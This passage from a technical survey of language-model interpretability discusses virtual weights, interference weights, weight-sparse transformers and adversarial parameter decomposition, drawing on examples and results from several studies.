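Virtual weights do not depend on a prompt, at least for connections that do not pass through attention. Ameisen and colleagues interpreted them most successfully for addition. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" had positive weights to features that promote numbers ending in 5.

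These weights come close to a general account of how the model adds. They show which features are involved and how those features connect, and they apply to every sum in the set. They also explain the model's unusual method, which combines rough estimates of the total with separate rules for the last digit. But addition is exceptionally convenient to study, because the researchers could test every possible input and see exactly when each feature was active.

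Elsewhere, Ameisen and colleagues found most virtual weights hard to understand. Many large weights connected features with no apparent relation. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight V_ij by a measure of how strongly the source feature i is active when the target feature j is:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies the weight between two features by the source's average activation when the target is active. A weight of 2 becomes 0 if the features are never active together, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 3 if the average is 30. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the texts used to compute the averages, although reading the weights was meant to avoid this dependence on data.

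The filter can also hide inhibition. If feature i always silences feature j, the two are never active together and the score is zero, even if the connection is essential. In the example at the start of this section, b also gets a score of zero if the unit is inactive whenever b is active.

### Interference weights

Unrelated features can have large virtual weights because a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions, which forces their directions to overlap. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose each should connect only to its own copy in the next layer, with a weight of 1. The dot products give this weight, but they also give an unwanted and unavoidable weight of −0.5 between every pair of different features.

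Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such side effects interference weights and suspect they may be the main obstacle to analysing models globally. In their toy network, 100 features share 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starting points, the intended weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two runs.

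One proposed definition of interference is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the features did not need to share dimensions. The other is any weight whose removal does not make the model's predictions worse. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because a transcoder with 30 million features has roughly 450 trillion pairs of features.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies the second definition to a real but very small transformer, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. These parameters become about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. After the token "IN", the largest direct weight promotes "utions". This continuation never occurs in the training data, so any effect the weight has makes the predictions worse.

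To find the weights that matter, they estimated how much each one changes the output probabilities:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here a is the list of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability p. A weight that adds 4 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives a result of about 0.0008, while one that adds only 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 gives 0.105. The large weight for "utions" therefore has little effect, because other parts of the model make that token very unlikely.

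Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest. Removing 70% of them raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from around 3.3. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Too many weights remained after filtering. From a sample, the researchers estimated that preserving 90% of the total benefit would take at least 2.4% of the virtual weights, which is about eight million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Filtering helps people read individual features, but it did not produce a short description of even this tiny model. The researchers suspect that improving the filter won't solve this and that they need better units.

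Ignoring interference may also make an account less general. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. An account that left out these weights might predict a model's behaviour on ordinary text but fail on the unusual inputs that worry auditors.

### Checking what a weight seems to mean

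Some of LRP's developers have combined weights with tests on inputs. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) splits each contribution of one transcoder feature to another into an activation and a virtual weight, and uses the weight to describe features without a dataset. Strong weights often matched the connections in attribution graphs, but some of these connections did not hold in other contexts, so a large weight was not enough to show that a connection holds generally.

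Their method, WeightLens, therefore has two safeguards. It uses only weights that lie several standard deviations from the average to propose tokens that should activate a feature. It then runs the model on each token and discards those that fail to activate the feature. In tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, its descriptions of features that respond to particular words regardless of context were as good as or better than those from methods based on activations over large datasets.

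This procedure is sound, but it works only for features that do not depend on context. For context-dependent features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, which goes back to collecting explanations of single inputs. It analyses contributions on 100 sampled texts per feature and groups the texts by which earlier features and attention heads contributed, much as SpRAy groups relevance maps.

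Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes transformers in which the vast majority of weights are zero and the remaining weights form simpler circuits for particular tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tested whether such weights have a consistent role across all kinds of text.

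They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each identifying the places where the weight should matter. They scored each program by restoring the weight only at those places and measuring how much of the lost performance returned, then doing the same for all other places. If removing the weight raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10, and restoring it where the program indicates lowers the loss to 3.02, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 3.09, the recovery there is 0.1. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, or 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75.

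A program could not pass by selecting more than half of all positions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also repeated the test on texts that the language model had not seen. The table gives the percentage of non-zero MLP weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Reliably above the pass mark on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
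| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models have the same architecture, so sparsity probably explains the difference between them. The last column also shows that an explanation can easily seem general when it is not. In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights had a convincing description on the original text, but hardly any of them proved reliable.

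This test measures whether an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention on new text, a question many of the relevance studies leave open. But a passing program shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight does there or how it combines with thousands of others. Even in the sparse models, most of the non-zero weights failed the test. The method is also of limited use for auditing an existing model, because someone would have to train a sparse one in its place, and sparsity reduces performance. Turner and colleagues add that Drori, in a replication, found small, readable circuits in sparse models that did not faithfully describe the models' computation.

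### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition looks for readable parts within the weights of an ordinary model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder:

$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{T}+\Delta$$

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads the activations along the direction V_c and writes along the direction U_c. For example, with V = (1, 1) and U = (0, 2), the activations (2, 1) give a reading of 3 and an output of (0, 6). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so features that share dimensions can still have separate subcomponents.

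Many different sums give the same matrix, so VPD needs further criteria. Training proceeds as follows:

1. An extra network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
2. The method weakens or removes the unnecessary subcomponents, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.
3. It adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates so that the model's output changes as little as possible.
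4. It penalises using many subcomponents on one input, and also penalises subcomponents that are necessary on many inputs, which encourages each to do one simple job.

VPD is adversarial because it tests harmful combinations of removals. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary test would treat both as unnecessary. An adversary would remove only one and shift the logit by 5, so VPD has to treat both as necessary. The positive rule hid a cancelling unit of this kind in an earlier example.

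Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available subcomponents hardly changed how many VPD used, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. VPD therefore seems less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow ones, as happened with "during".

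VPD also covers attention. One subcomponent in the queries responds to forms of "to be", and one in the keys responds to "it". Their weights interact strongly, mostly in a single attention head, so the model attends from "is" back to "it". A reader might expect from the weights alone that this happens even where the two words are unrelated, and it often does.

The decomposition is far from complete. With only the subcomponents that VPD identified as necessary, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversarial search for a harmful combination did moderate damage in 20 steps and changed the output drastically in 160. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models as large as those relevance patching can handle.

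### Six parts or 150

In one case study, the model had to continue "The princess lost" and gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her", first by simply removing everything else and then with adversarial combinations as well. The table shows the probability of "her" under three tests:

| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Others weakened at random | Others weakened adversarially |
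|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female, and two respond to the verb. Together they even predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they do better than the full model, which is a reason to doubt them as an explanation. The full model also contains parts that favour other words, and the six subcomponents work only when all these parts are absent.

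A circuit found by relevance patching can pass the usual tests, which typically set everything outside it to average activations, and still omit much of what the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers select parts without adversarial tests. That would include Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution. It came first on a public benchmark of circuits, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, but its training does not search for ways to break the behaviour.

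The researchers also edited the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its writing direction to promote the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The decomposition let them correctly predict the effect of changing the weights, which a relevance map alone cannot do. However, they had picked an unusually easy case, and a conventional method that learned the new behaviour from 947 examples had fewer side effects.

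### From a graph to a calculation

Bushnaq and colleagues also drew attribution graphs between their subcomponents, but state that explaining such a graph does not explain the model's computation. A graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input. Like a relevance map, it doesn't contain the function that connects them, so nobody can use it to calculate the output without running the model. Weights supply part of the missing function, but a complete account would also have to describe what happens when several subcomponents act on the same nonlinear unit. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on this.

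They also state a condition for combining explanations of single inputs. Suppose the subcomponents in S₁ explain the output for input x₁, and those in S₂ explain it for x₂. Both explanations should still hold when all these subcomponents are present:

$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2),\qquad f(x_2\mid S_2)\approx f(x_2\mid S_1\cup S_2)$$

Explanations that are correct for individual inputs can fail when combined. For example, a model that doubles its input has a single weight of 2, which we can write as 2 + 2 − 2. The first term alone explains the output for the input 1, and the second term alone explains the output for the input 3, since they give the right answers, 2 and 6. But if we keep both terms and leave out the −2, the weight becomes 4 and the answers become 4 and 12. The two explanations are like entries in a lookup table, and they don't describe how the model handles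 other inputs.

The adversarial training is meant to rule out such cases by requiring the output to stay the same when unnecessary parts are present in any combination. Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can combine tiny disturbances from many parts that hardly matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the changes people are likely to make when studying or editing the model.

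Researchers could apply the same condition to circuits chosen by relevance. The neuron circuits for different examples of a task had few neurons in common, so a general account might have to combine them. Researchers could test whether combining them is legitimate by keeping the neurons from two examples' circuits active and checking whether the model still gives the right output for each example. They could also restore other neurons in harmful combinations instead of holding them all at their averages.
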